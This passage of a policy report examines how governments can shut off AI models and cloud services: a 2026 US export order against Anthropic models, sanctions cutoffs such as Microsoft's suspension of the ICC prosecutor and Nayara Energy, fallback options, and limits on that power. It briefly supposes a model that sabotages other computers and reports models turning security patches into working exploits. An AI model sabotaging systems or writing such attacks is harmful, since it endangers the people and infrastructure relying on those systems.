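Lutnick gave only a general reason for the order. According to iTnews, he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic says he gave no specific details. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked on 18 June for the facts behind that finding and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging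 technology. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced his shutdown bill five weeks later. A law could require officials to give the company their evidence immediately and publish as much of it as security allows.

Anthropic had no independent body to turn to outside the courts. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. A right to a ruling within days would have helped both Anthropic and Legion, and might have settled whether access is an export.

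Anthropic objected to the process. It said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would make a pretext easier to expose. It would do less to limit the bargaining power the switch gives the government, since a company facing a lawful shutdown would also promise a great deal to avoid it.

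### What allied governments asked for

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the shutdown. "The other six are quite annoyed and upset," Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). The leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that letting European companies use the best models safely was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and America, The National (2026) reported.

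In their joint statement on 17 June, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on AI and asked officials to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

Britain asked for its own exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union held separate talks with the White House. A Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty, but added that Europe's measures should not discriminate against its partners.

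The allies mostly asked for access, which is understandable because their banks and power companies needed the models to find security flaws. But a list of trusted partners would still let Washington decide who was on it. When Lutnick approved his own list on 26 June, he kept the right to remove any organisation at any time. The hospital in Rotterdam might get its model back under such a scheme, but it would still depend on the American government's goodwill.

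## How sanctions have cut customers off from cloud services

Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic specified two models that the company could no longer export, but sanctions can cut a customer off without such a letter. A government puts a person or company on a list, and suppliers stop serving them, often before anyone has established whether the law requires it. This happened in five cases between 2018 and 2025. In each case, the government wanted to punish somebody or apply pressure, not stop a dangerous computer system, but the same process could stop a model running in the cloud.

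### Suspend first, ask later

American sanctions generally make it illegal for American companies to provide services to the sanctioned person. Companies that break this rule risk civil fines, and the people responsible can face up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), a summary of a British parliamentary letter, puts American sanctions penalties at $265.7 million in 2025, compared with £3.7 million in Britain since 2022.

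The European Union's rules reach cloud services less directly. When the EU lists a target, it freezes the target's assets and forbids anyone under EU jurisdiction to make "economic resources" available to it. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) quotes European Commission guidance that these can include "labour and services" as well as physical goods such as buildings or oil, so an email account might count. The rules allow some exceptions, and a government can issue a licence permitting what the sanctions would otherwise forbid. Both take time to work out, and a multinational with European staff and servers may find it simplest to suspend the customer worldwide in the meantime.

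Suppose, for example, that a provider makes $500,000 a year in profit from a customer, and that serving the customer for two more weeks while lawyers study the sanctions might lead to a $10 million fine. Suspending the customer for those two weeks would cost the provider about $20,000. If it would lose nothing else, the provider will suspend the customer whenever it thinks the chance of a fine is above 0.2%. The customer might lose millions in those two weeks, but these losses won't affect the provider's decision unless a court can make the provider pay for them.

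### Who disconnected the prosecutor?

On 6 February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, whose judges had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

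Khan was a user of Microsoft's services, but the customer was the court, which the United States had not yet sanctioned. Either Microsoft or the court could therefore have disconnected him. At first, Microsoft said only that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement could be true even if Microsoft itself had blocked Khan's account. Techzine reported that neither Microsoft nor the court would explain how he lost access.

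The denial still helped Microsoft. When an MP asked what the case meant for the British government's use of Microsoft products, ministers replied in July that the company had strongly denied the reports and that it would be inappropriate to comment further (Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025)).

Microsoft made a stronger claim on 10 February 2026, when Hugh Milward, one of its vice-presidents, told MPs that ending Khan's access was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's. He compared the court to Parliament's IT department, which decides whether an MP's email works (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a *Register* report summarised in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Chavez adds that the correction followed reporting that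 Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

The correction doesn't establish who disabled the account, but that hardly matters if the reported warning is accurate. A court employee may have disabled it, but only because Microsoft was threatening a much larger cutoff. Microsoft might reply that it couldn't legally serve the court while Khan was among its users. But the sanctions named only Khan, and disconnecting him alone would have been a narrower response than threatening all his colleagues.

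According to a German business magazine cited by Heise online, Microsoft's lawyers have since reached a different view, that Microsoft only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide for themselves which employees may use it. This view would protect a court from losing its service because one official was sanctioned, but it would not help if a government sanctioned the court itself.

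### Sanctions on the whole court

The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 9 October 2026, after adding at least ten judges and prosecutors to those it had already sanctioned. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to continue a campaign "to dismantle the ICC, piece by piece" (*The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that American businesses have six months to end their ties with the court.

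In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software stores and analyses evidence. Its prosecutors also use AI to process submissions from witnesses and governments. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies the court's technology, had told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole institution would "bring things to a halt".

The International Criminal Court may not have lost its American software yet, because the US government seems to have made an exception. According to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the US Treasury issued a licence on the day of the announcement that lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a report by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which had obtained a comment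 from the State Department. If the report is right, the six-month deadline matters mainly for other suppliers.

The court would then keep its software under a licence from a government that has promised to dismantle the court. The Treasury can generally withdraw such a licence at any time. The court's position would be much like that of Pettit's slave, whose kind master could still interfere at will, except that Rubio has not treated the court kindly.

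Individual officials have had less protection. *Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026) describes judges and prosecutors losing bank accounts, credit cards and digital services. Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

Europeans cite Khan's email as a warning about America. Two months after the Associated Press story, the EU's own sanctions led to a larger cutoff. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company, because the Russian state oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it and Nayara's exports helped Russia earn money from oil. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

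Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). In the meantime, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider.

Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was applying European law in a country where it had no force. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. The court formally notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025).

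The court never ruled on the dispute, although Nayara described the result as a decision in its favour. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its case. Yadav (2025) explains in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* that the judge saw no reason to keep the case open and left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred.

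The lawsuit may not have been the only reason Microsoft restored Nayara's services. Microsoft said it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity" (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025). Christakis found no published licence and no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension or the restoration. Perhaps officials reassured Microsoft privately, or its lawyers decided that the law had never required a complete suspension. Either way, the company could have held those discussions before cutting Nayara off.

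Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara probably did less damage than the rest of the sanctions. Nayara had to run its refinery at a lower rate because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of storage, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). After Microsoft restored the services, Nayara said there had been "no disruption to business continuity". A suspension might have done much more damage to a company that used a cloud model to run its refinery.

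### Venezuela, Iran and Amsterdam

The three remaining cases come mainly from Christakis. In October 2019 Adobe, the American company behind Photoshop, announced that it would close its subscription services to everyone in Venezuela to comply with an order by President Trump. The order blocked the property of Venezuela's government and did not target private customers such as freelance designers. Adobe gave customers about three weeks to download their files. After talks with American officials, it obtained a licence and restored the service.

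The November 2018 cutoff of Iranian banks shows that American sanctions can also deter foreign providers from serving customers. Unlike the 2012 disconnection, it went against the EU's wishes. The EU had updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions on Iran, but SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, suspended some of the banks anyway. SWIFT called the step "regrettable" but necessary for the financial system's stability, and the EU could only express regret. SWIFT had more to fear from the United States, which can punish foreign companies that deal with its targets, than from the EU.

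Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, Alfa Bank. After America and Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank in 2022, other banks blocked the Dutch bank's accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. A court declared it bankrupt in April, although it had enough assets to cover its debts and the EU had not sanctioned it. Christakis attributes the collapse to both the financial boycott and the loss of digital services, so it isn't clear whether losing its software alone would have bankrupted it.

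| Subject | Listing government | Provider | Notice | Remedy | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some Iranian banks, 2018 | United States | SWIFT | Washington announced the sanctions six months ahead | None that worked | No known restoration |
| Adobe's customers in Venezuela, 2019 | United States | Adobe | About three weeks | Licence obtained by Adobe | Weeks |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | United States and Britain | Banks and digital suppliers | Unclear | None in time | Never |
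| Karim Khan, ICC, 2025 | United States | Microsoft | Microsoft and the court were in contact from February | None known for the email account | No known restoration |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | European Union | Microsoft | None, according to Nayara | Lawsuit in Delhi, alongside Microsoft's talks with the EU | Two days after the court's notice |

### A court with leverage

Nayara did best because Microsoft had a subsidiary in India that an Indian judge could give orders to. Nayara was also lucky that the US government had not told Microsoft to stop serving it, so Microsoft could obey the Delhi court without defying its own government. If a Dutch judge ordered Microsoft to keep serving a customer on the US sanctions list, the company would risk prosecution in the United States by complying. The hospital in Rotterdam therefore can't assume that a local court would help it as quickly.

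The Venezuelan customers didn't need to go to court because Adobe wanted their business and negotiated with the American government for them. Such negotiation works if the government doesn't much mind the service continuing. The American government had no dispute with Venezuelan designers, but it wanted to isolate Iranian banks.

A subject may also struggle to find the right party to sue. The EU had not ordered Microsoft to suspend Nayara's service, and Microsoft could cite EU law. Microsoft pointed to the International Criminal Court in Khan's case. An explicit order at least identifies the official who made the decision and gives the subject something to challenge.

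### How often providers go too far

Christakis concludes that sanctions have rarely cut off core digital services, and that the cutoffs have been narrow. The cases broadly fit that description, except Adobe's, which covered a whole country. But a narrow listing can still hurt people who aren't on it, such as Nayara's employees or the Dutch bank's customers. The American, British and European governments have all caused cutoffs, so a customer can't escape the risk by switching among providers from these places.

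Providers' incentives give good reason to expect "overcompliance", or cutting off more than the sanctions require. Adobe's plan for Venezuela and Microsoft's reported warning to the ICC look like examples, and Nayara's case may be another. The Dutch government was concerned enough about this danger to talk to companies about it, according to CIO Rijk's briefing note *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025).

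However, American technology companies kept serving the ICC for more than a year while the government sanctioned one official after another. Milward also told MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". The invented example leaves out the trust a company would lose by cutting off a customer, which matters more when the customer is a well-known court than when it is an obscure small firm.

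These five cases were chosen because they attracted attention, so they don't show how often sanctions cut customers off. A small company that loses its account may never make the news. Nobody has published a count of cutoffs caused by sanctions, or of listed customers whose providers read the law carefully and kept serving them. Two of the five subjects got their service back, but that 40% isn't a reliable estimate of other customers' chances. Two of the cases are also mainly about banking, where providers have dealt with sanctions for much longer than AI companies have.

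The list also leaves out customers that gave in before anyone cut them off. The ICC's experience suggests how that can happen. Its staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft left, and Thorne says the prosecutors' work slowed in the first few months because nobody knew what might break the sanctions. Microsoft was still serving the court at the time, so a count of cutoffs would include Khan's email account but not the delayed investigations.

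## Whether a fallback protects the customer without defeating the safety purpose

The International Criminal Court's backups would save its evidence if Microsoft withdrew its services, but the court would still need working software to search that evidence. Likewise, a customer that depends on an AI model needs a substitute model, computers to run it on, and people who can maintain both.

Which substitute will help depends on what the cutoff targets. The June order named two models, so Anthropic's customers could still use any other model. When sanctions name a customer, American suppliers generally can't provide it with any model.

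### A second supplier or an older model

The simplest fallback is an account with another developer. It costs little to keep, because developers mostly charge by use, and switching to it can require only a tiny technical change. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying that Chinese model on the day it came out by giving his existing software a new web address, key and model name. A hospital would have far more to do, because it would have to check that the new model reads its scans as accurately as the old one. If it had checked in advance, it might be able to switch within hours.

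A second supplier helps in a commercial dispute, a breakdown or an order against one model, but not under American sanctions if both suppliers are American. It also needs spare computers, and when a big developer goes offline, all its customers want the same spare capacity at once.

An older model from the same developer largely avoids that problem, because the developer can run it on the chips that the withdrawn model leaves idle. Staff who used the older model a few months ago will also know what mistakes it makes. But a supplier that isn't allowed to serve the hospital can't offer it an older model either.

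### Microsoft's pledge and the code in Switzerland

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral party, which releases the code to the customer if an agreed event occurs, typically the supplier's bankruptcy. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised a fallback similar to escrow, in which it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services.

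According to Microsoft's progress report, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), the promise to go to court is now binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The report doesn't mention the Swiss copy. The hospital in Rotterdam is not a national government, so its contract may not include the binding promise. The promise is about suspending "cloud operations in Europe", so it also might not cover an order that named a single customer.

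Microsoft's president said the continuity arrangements would begin if the company were losing in court (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). But an order can take effect at once, as the June one did. Unless a judge suspended it immediately, Microsoft would have to stop service while it contested the order, so its customers would need the fallback on the first day.

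The partner would then have to turn the code into a running service. The criteria that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, published in April 2026 show how much this involves. They call for a cloud provider to keep a daily copy of the source code in the EU, along with its own systems for building the software, so that it can repair flaws without outside help. Critics think this is too much for smaller European companies (heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*). The criteria are voluntary (arc42's *C3A*), and Microsoft's pledge doesn't mention daily copies or build systems.

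American export law can also apply to American technology abroad, so an order might forbid Microsoft to release the code or the partner to use it. A partner with no American business could risk defying the order, but a large one might give in, as SWIFT did over Iran. The partner would be in a stronger position if it already held the code and the licence, because it would need nothing more from Microsoft.

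Even a successful release might restore the hospital's email but not its AI, because the pledge covers Microsoft's code, and a service built on another developer's model also needs that model's weights. Developers could put weights in escrow too, but whoever stored them would have to protect them as securely as the developer does.

Microsoft has a second arrangement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that runs Microsoft software in German data centres. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement to keep customers working if sanctions restrict Microsoft's European services. Microsoft describes it as an option for public bodies and highly regulated customers to move to a European-run environment if a non-European government legally bars Microsoft from serving them. The hospital could well qualify, but Nayara would not have, because it lost its service under European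 sanctions. Microsoft's description gives no deadline for the move and no capacity figure. Microsoft has more than 200 data centres in Europe, so Delos could hardly take in most of Microsoft's European customers at once.

### Amazon's European cloud

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026, so its customers wouldn't have to move in the middle of a crisis. *Design approach*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a system separate from the company's other data centres, with its own accounts, billing, internet addressing and security certificates. Only staff in the EU control it. The company says those staff also have independent access to a replica of the source code they need to maintain the service, and that the cloud could run "indefinitely" if it lost its connection to the rest of the world (AWS).

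That is a strong defence against a cut cable or a command from Seattle. It is weaker against a legal order, because the order would bind Amazon, which owns the German companies that run the service. Turner, writing on the technology site DIGIT, reports that AWS said the cloud could keep operating even under American restrictions. That may well be technically possible, but the owner of a German company of this type can normally instruct its managing directors and replace them. The directors could refuse an unlawful instruction, but the EU law against obeying American sanctions covers only a short list of them.

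AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* discusses government demands for data at length, but doesn't explain what the German companies would do if ordered to suspend a customer. It notes that American executive actions cannot contradict laws passed by Congress. This offers little reassurance, because Congress passed the main law that lets presidents impose sanctions.

If the United States sanctioned one customer, AWS would probably suspend that customer or ask for a licence. If it banned supplies to the whole European cloud, the data centres would stop receiving new chips and lose the work of Amazon's global teams, who still develop the services. A European government might take over the operation rather than let it decline. The BSI's criteria provide for a handover to the German authorities, with staff and materials, but only in a defence emergency (heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is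 truly sovereign*). Chavez thinks measures like Amazon's and Microsoft's can at least slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it.

### How long a disconnected system lasts

A customer can also run cloud software on its own machines. Microsoft sells a product for this called Azure Local, but the ordinary version has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days, according to DeMichillie's *Azure Local* (2025). In February 2026, Microsoft released a version that works without a connection (Microsoft, 2026). It needs extra servers because the customer has to run the management software that Microsoft would otherwise provide. According to Microsoft's *Disconnected operations overview*, customers also had to show a valid business need and wait for approval during the trial period, which meant that Microsoft decided which customers could protect themselves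 against losing its services.

Customers of the disconnected version install a monthly package of updates without going online (Microsoft), but Microsoft still has to provide the package. Microsoft's *Release information 23H2*, written for an earlier release, suggests that if the packages stopped, nothing would change on the first day. After six months, Microsoft would stop supporting the installed release, though the software would keep running. After a year, security certificates could expire and the customer could lose some control over its virtual machines.

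Attackers could cause trouble much sooner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Each fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and a customer that has lost its updates still has that flaw. Christakis similarly warns that isolated systems lose the speed of global patching. A system with no outside connections is much safer, but a hospital has to exchange scans with other hospitals. Amazon's "indefinitely" therefore depends on whether its European staff could write their own security fixes for years.

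The model's weights give the same quality of answer after three years as on the first day, provided the chips still work.

### Open-weight models and the three-month gap

A customer that falls back on an open-weight model, which nobody can revoke, gives up less quality than it would have a few years ago. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same overall test score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January.

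The gap may be wider on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private ones, which developers can't train for. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Those models don't matter to a hospital worried about a cutoff, because it never had access to them.

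Running such a model is expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 1.1 terabytes of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips would barely hold them, and a server with eight costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The hospital could rent chips instead, but an American order could stop an American cloud company from providing them.

| Fallback | What a US order could still stop | What is likely to go wrong first |
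|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Every American supplier, if sanctions name the customer | No spare capacity |
| Older model from the same supplier | The supplier's whole service to a sanctioned customer | The developer retires the model |
| Code in escrow | Release of the code, or the partner's use of it | The partner needs time to build a service |
| Amazon's European cloud | Service to a sanctioned customer, new chips and updates | American updates stop |
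| Licensed model on the customer's machines | New versions, support and replacement chips | Security fixes stop |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Replacement chips and American support software | The customer lacks the staff to maintain it |

There is little direct evidence on how long organisations take to switch AI models. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to replace Claude. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, a planned move of some 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software took about six months and finished in October 2025. Chatelain's (2026) French parliamentary report, *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique*, estimates that public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe and could already replace €1 billion of it. It also finds that private companies have taken no concrete action.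 So a suitable substitute often exists, but few customers have one ready to use.

### The copy that also survives a justified stop

A fallback copy that keeps working after a wrongful shutdown will also keep working after a justified one. If a developer discovers that its model sabotages other computers, a hospital running the same weights on its own servers has the same problem, and the developer can't shut that copy down.

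In the earlier invented example, the off-switch prevents 10 units of harm a year and wrongful stops cause 2 units of loss. A fallback that reduces the loss from each wrongful stop from 100 units to 25 saves 1.5 units a year. If it also lets through more than 15% of the harm the switch would have prevented, it increases the total loss across all parties. The subject would still want the fallback, because even if it made the switch useless, the subject would gain 1.5 units and lose only its own 0.5 units of protection. Customers therefore can't be left to decide alone how complete a copy to keep.

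How much risk a fallback copy adds depends on the danger the stop was meant to prevent. In June, officials feared that outsiders would use Fable 5 to attack computers. A private copy that only radiologists could use would have added little to that risk, unless somebody stole it. A copy adds more risk when the model itself is faulty, because every copy has the same fault. If the danger is the customer, such as a group planning attacks, any fallback helps the very party the stop was meant to block. An escrow agreement can address that last case by limiting release to hospitals and other essential services, but someone still has to judge whether the stop was justified before releasing the model.

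With an open-weight model, attackers can already download the weights, so one more hospital doing so adds almost nothing to the danger.

### Falling back to a weaker model

The best general answer is to keep a weaker or previously approved model ready, so that a hospital can go on reading scans while the dangerous capability stays off. The American shutdown bill lists this option, and many of Anthropic's customers did this in June without any plan. Because the best models improve so quickly, customers often give up little. A hospital that went back to a six-month-old model could still diagnose patients as it did six months earlier.

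If the hospital kept the older model on its own machines, it would be protected against sanctions too. It could limit the risk further by giving the model no internet access and letting it do nothing except label scans. A model this restricted could do very little damage outside the hospital, even if it were faulty.

The fallback has to be weaker at the dangerous task, and a model's age is a poor guide to that. In Anthropic's tests, even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack code as Fable 5. Raschka's figures also imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download from 4 November, has a higher overall score than Fable 5, which officials had withdrawn less than five months before. An overall score doesn't measure hacking, but as the best models improve, a rule that approved any model three months behind them would soon approve models as capable as the ones it was meant to exclude.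 A regulator should test each fallback for the specific abilities it is worried about.

### When the older model is not enough

A fallback model doesn't protect the customer when the essential work needs the dangerous capability. A power company might use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its control software before attackers do, but the ability to find flaws is also what made the model dangerous. If the company went back to a model that couldn't find them, attackers, who wouldn't have to obey the order, would have the advantage if they had a better one. The company needs an exemption to keep using Mythos 5 under supervision, like the one that approved American organisations received in June. That protects the grid only if officials grant it quickly, and those organisations waited two weeks.

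A fallback can also fail because the customer has changed. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 200 scans a night, 20 of them urgent. The old model missed 4% of the urgent scans, but radiologists caught most of its mistakes. The new model misses only 1%, so the hospital now has fewer radiologists on duty at night. If it went back to the old model for 18 days, the length of the June order, the model would miss about 14 urgent scans instead of 4, with fewer radiologists to catch them. That hospital's fallback has to include on-call radiologists as well as a model.

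The older model might also share the fault that led to the stop, especially if the developer trained both versions in the same way. A model from another developer is safer in that case, though its developer may have used much of the same training data. For work that no earlier model could do, the only fallback may be people, who lose the skill if they never practise. A hospital can test in advance how well it would cope by running the older model alongside the new one for a few weeks and counting what the older one misses.

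## Whether governments can bind themselves not to misuse the switch

Even a hospital with a well-tested fallback would lose something in a cutoff, so it also has reason to want a promise that no government will order one without good cause. Such a promise is hard to believe. Chavez describes the American position as "permanent power, temporary restraint". The laws behind sanctions and export controls stay in force until Congress repeals them, while a promise to use them sparingly usually rests on an executive order or policy statement that the next president can cancel at once.

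A new president has already reversed part of American AI policy. In 2023 President Biden ordered leading developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, then in June 2026 introduced a voluntary version of the reviews he had ended. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract with an American cloud company will go through at least two presidential elections before the contract ends.

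### Chavez's rules for American cutoffs

Chavez, who has held senior policy jobs at Google and Microsoft, published his proposal nine days after the government lifted its order against Anthropic. His rules would protect allies and trusted partners, as long as they kept their own security commitments. The rules would focus on systems whose failure would hurt the public, such as those in hospitals and critical infrastructure.

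- Officials could cut off a partner only for a listed reason. The partner might have dodged sanctions, passed technology to a banned buyer, put it to a forbidden military or spying purpose, had a grave lapse in security or stolen a model's weights. The list ends with "similar damaging actions".
- They would normally give notice first and let the partner fix the problem.
- They would name the law they were using, so that nobody could pass off the cutoff as the provider's own decision.
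- They could move faster in an emergency, which the rules would define narrowly.
- They would try lesser steps before a full cutoff, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. AI systems used for health care and other essential public services would keep running even after a full cutoff.
- If the worry was a model and not a partner's conduct, they would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest one that worked.

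Under current rules, by contrast, the government can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". The June order restricted every foreigner, so it would have had trouble meeting the last of Chavez's conditions.

The list of grounds for a cutoff isn't really closed, because it includes "similar damaging actions," and an official looking for a pretext would start with that phrase. Chavez also wants partners to be able to contest a cutoff, but he doesn't say who would hear the case. Without an independent judge, the official who wants the cutoff would also decide whether the partner's conduct justified it.

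He would begin with the American AI Exports Program, which gives selected AI exports diplomatic and financial support. Each deal would require the government to follow the rules and the provider to offer protections such as customer-held encryption keys, continuity plans and a workable way to leave. Once the terms had worked in practice, Congress would write them into law for all American providers.

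### Christakis's rules for several governments

After European sanctions led Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara Energy, Christakis proposed in September 2025 that democracies agree on common rules, because several governments can cause a cutoff. The rules would define how sanctions apply to digital services, let officials in different countries consult each other quickly, keep essential and humanitarian services running, and guarantee basic due process.

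Christakis takes as his model the OECD's work on government access to data held by companies. In 2022 the OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, declared that such access should have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and be subject to oversight, transparency and redress. He would apply the same principles to cutoffs.

Defining in advance what sanctions cover would address providers cutting off more than the law requires, a problem Chavez's rules mostly leave alone. If Europe had said whether email counts as an "economic resource", Microsoft could have checked before suspending Nayara. But India doesn't recognise unilateral sanctions, so it and Europe might never have agreed on a definition. The OECD declaration isn't legally binding, and a hospital couldn't use a similar one to get its service back.

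Christakis concedes that the political climate is poor for a large agreement. Talks between the European Union and the United States on sharing electronic evidence began in 2019 and had stalled by September 2025. Chavez's plan has the practical advantage that the US government could start it alone.

### A capability the United States gave up

The nearest precedent for renouncing an off-switch is in satellite navigation. Under a feature called Selective Availability, the American military used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, leaving errors of up to about 100 metres. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended this from midnight on 1 May and said civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately.

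By then the feature had little military value. Engineers had learned to place a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, measure the error there and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) explains that these corrections cancelled out the degradation for surveyors, pilots and others who needed high precision. The military was also working on ways to deny the signal in a particular region instead of degrading it worldwide, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website.

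Breaking the promise would also have been expensive. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market for GPS applications would double from $8 billion within three years.

In September 2007 the US government went further and decided to buy future GPS satellites that couldn't degrade the civilian signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said the decision showed that users could count on GPS. The first of these satellites didn't reach orbit until December 2018, so for more than 18 years the promise not to degrade the signal depended mainly on policy. The government kept it through the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which is good evidence that a government can keep such a promise even in wartime if it has a better alternative.

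Narrower controls could make it easier for governments to show restraint with AI. Officials who can disable one capability or suspend one group of users have less need to withdraw a whole model, just as generals had less need to degrade GPS everywhere once they could jam it in one region. Building such controls might therefore protect foreign customers as much as another promise not to misuse the switch.

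The United States gave up Selective Availability, its ability to degrade civilian GPS signals, but giving up an AI off-switch is harder. Chip makers can leave out a remote off-switch, and a developer can hand over a model's weights, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can always stop running it. A shutdown might also be the only quick way to halt a dangerous AI system, and a government that had given up the power to order one would miss it much more than the US military missed Selective Availability.

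Europe had already started building Galileo, its own navigation system, before the 2007 decision, and Chavez notes that the assurance didn't change Europe's plans. A government that waits to make such a promise until customers have begun to leave may retain very few of them.

### Limits that cost something to break

Two other precedents show what can make a government keep its promises, although they concern the power to obtain data rather than the power to cut off a service.

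In 2006 *The New York Times* revealed that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, the bank-messaging company. Under pressure from allies, Washington accepted limits on the data, European oversight of each request and a right to redress. The Europeans had leverage because SWIFT had stopped storing European messages in the United States by 2010. When the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, the Treasury lost access to that data until the two sides signed a stricter agreement.

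The oversight was weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol, the EU's police agency, found that American requests were too vague for Europol to check properly, yet Europol had approved them all. The limits also applied only to data, so they did not stop SWIFT from disconnecting Iranian banks in 2018 under the threat of American sanctions.

Executive Order 14086, which Biden signed in October 2022, restricts American surveillance of foreigners to what is necessary and proportionate. It also created a special court to review their complaints. The order is the foundation of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from Europe to America. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the framework in 2025, and an appeal was pending in July 2026.

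Trump revoked Biden's order on AI but left this one in force. A likely reason is that revoking it would give the EU grounds to suspend the framework, which thousands of American companies rely on. The threat is believable because the EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020.

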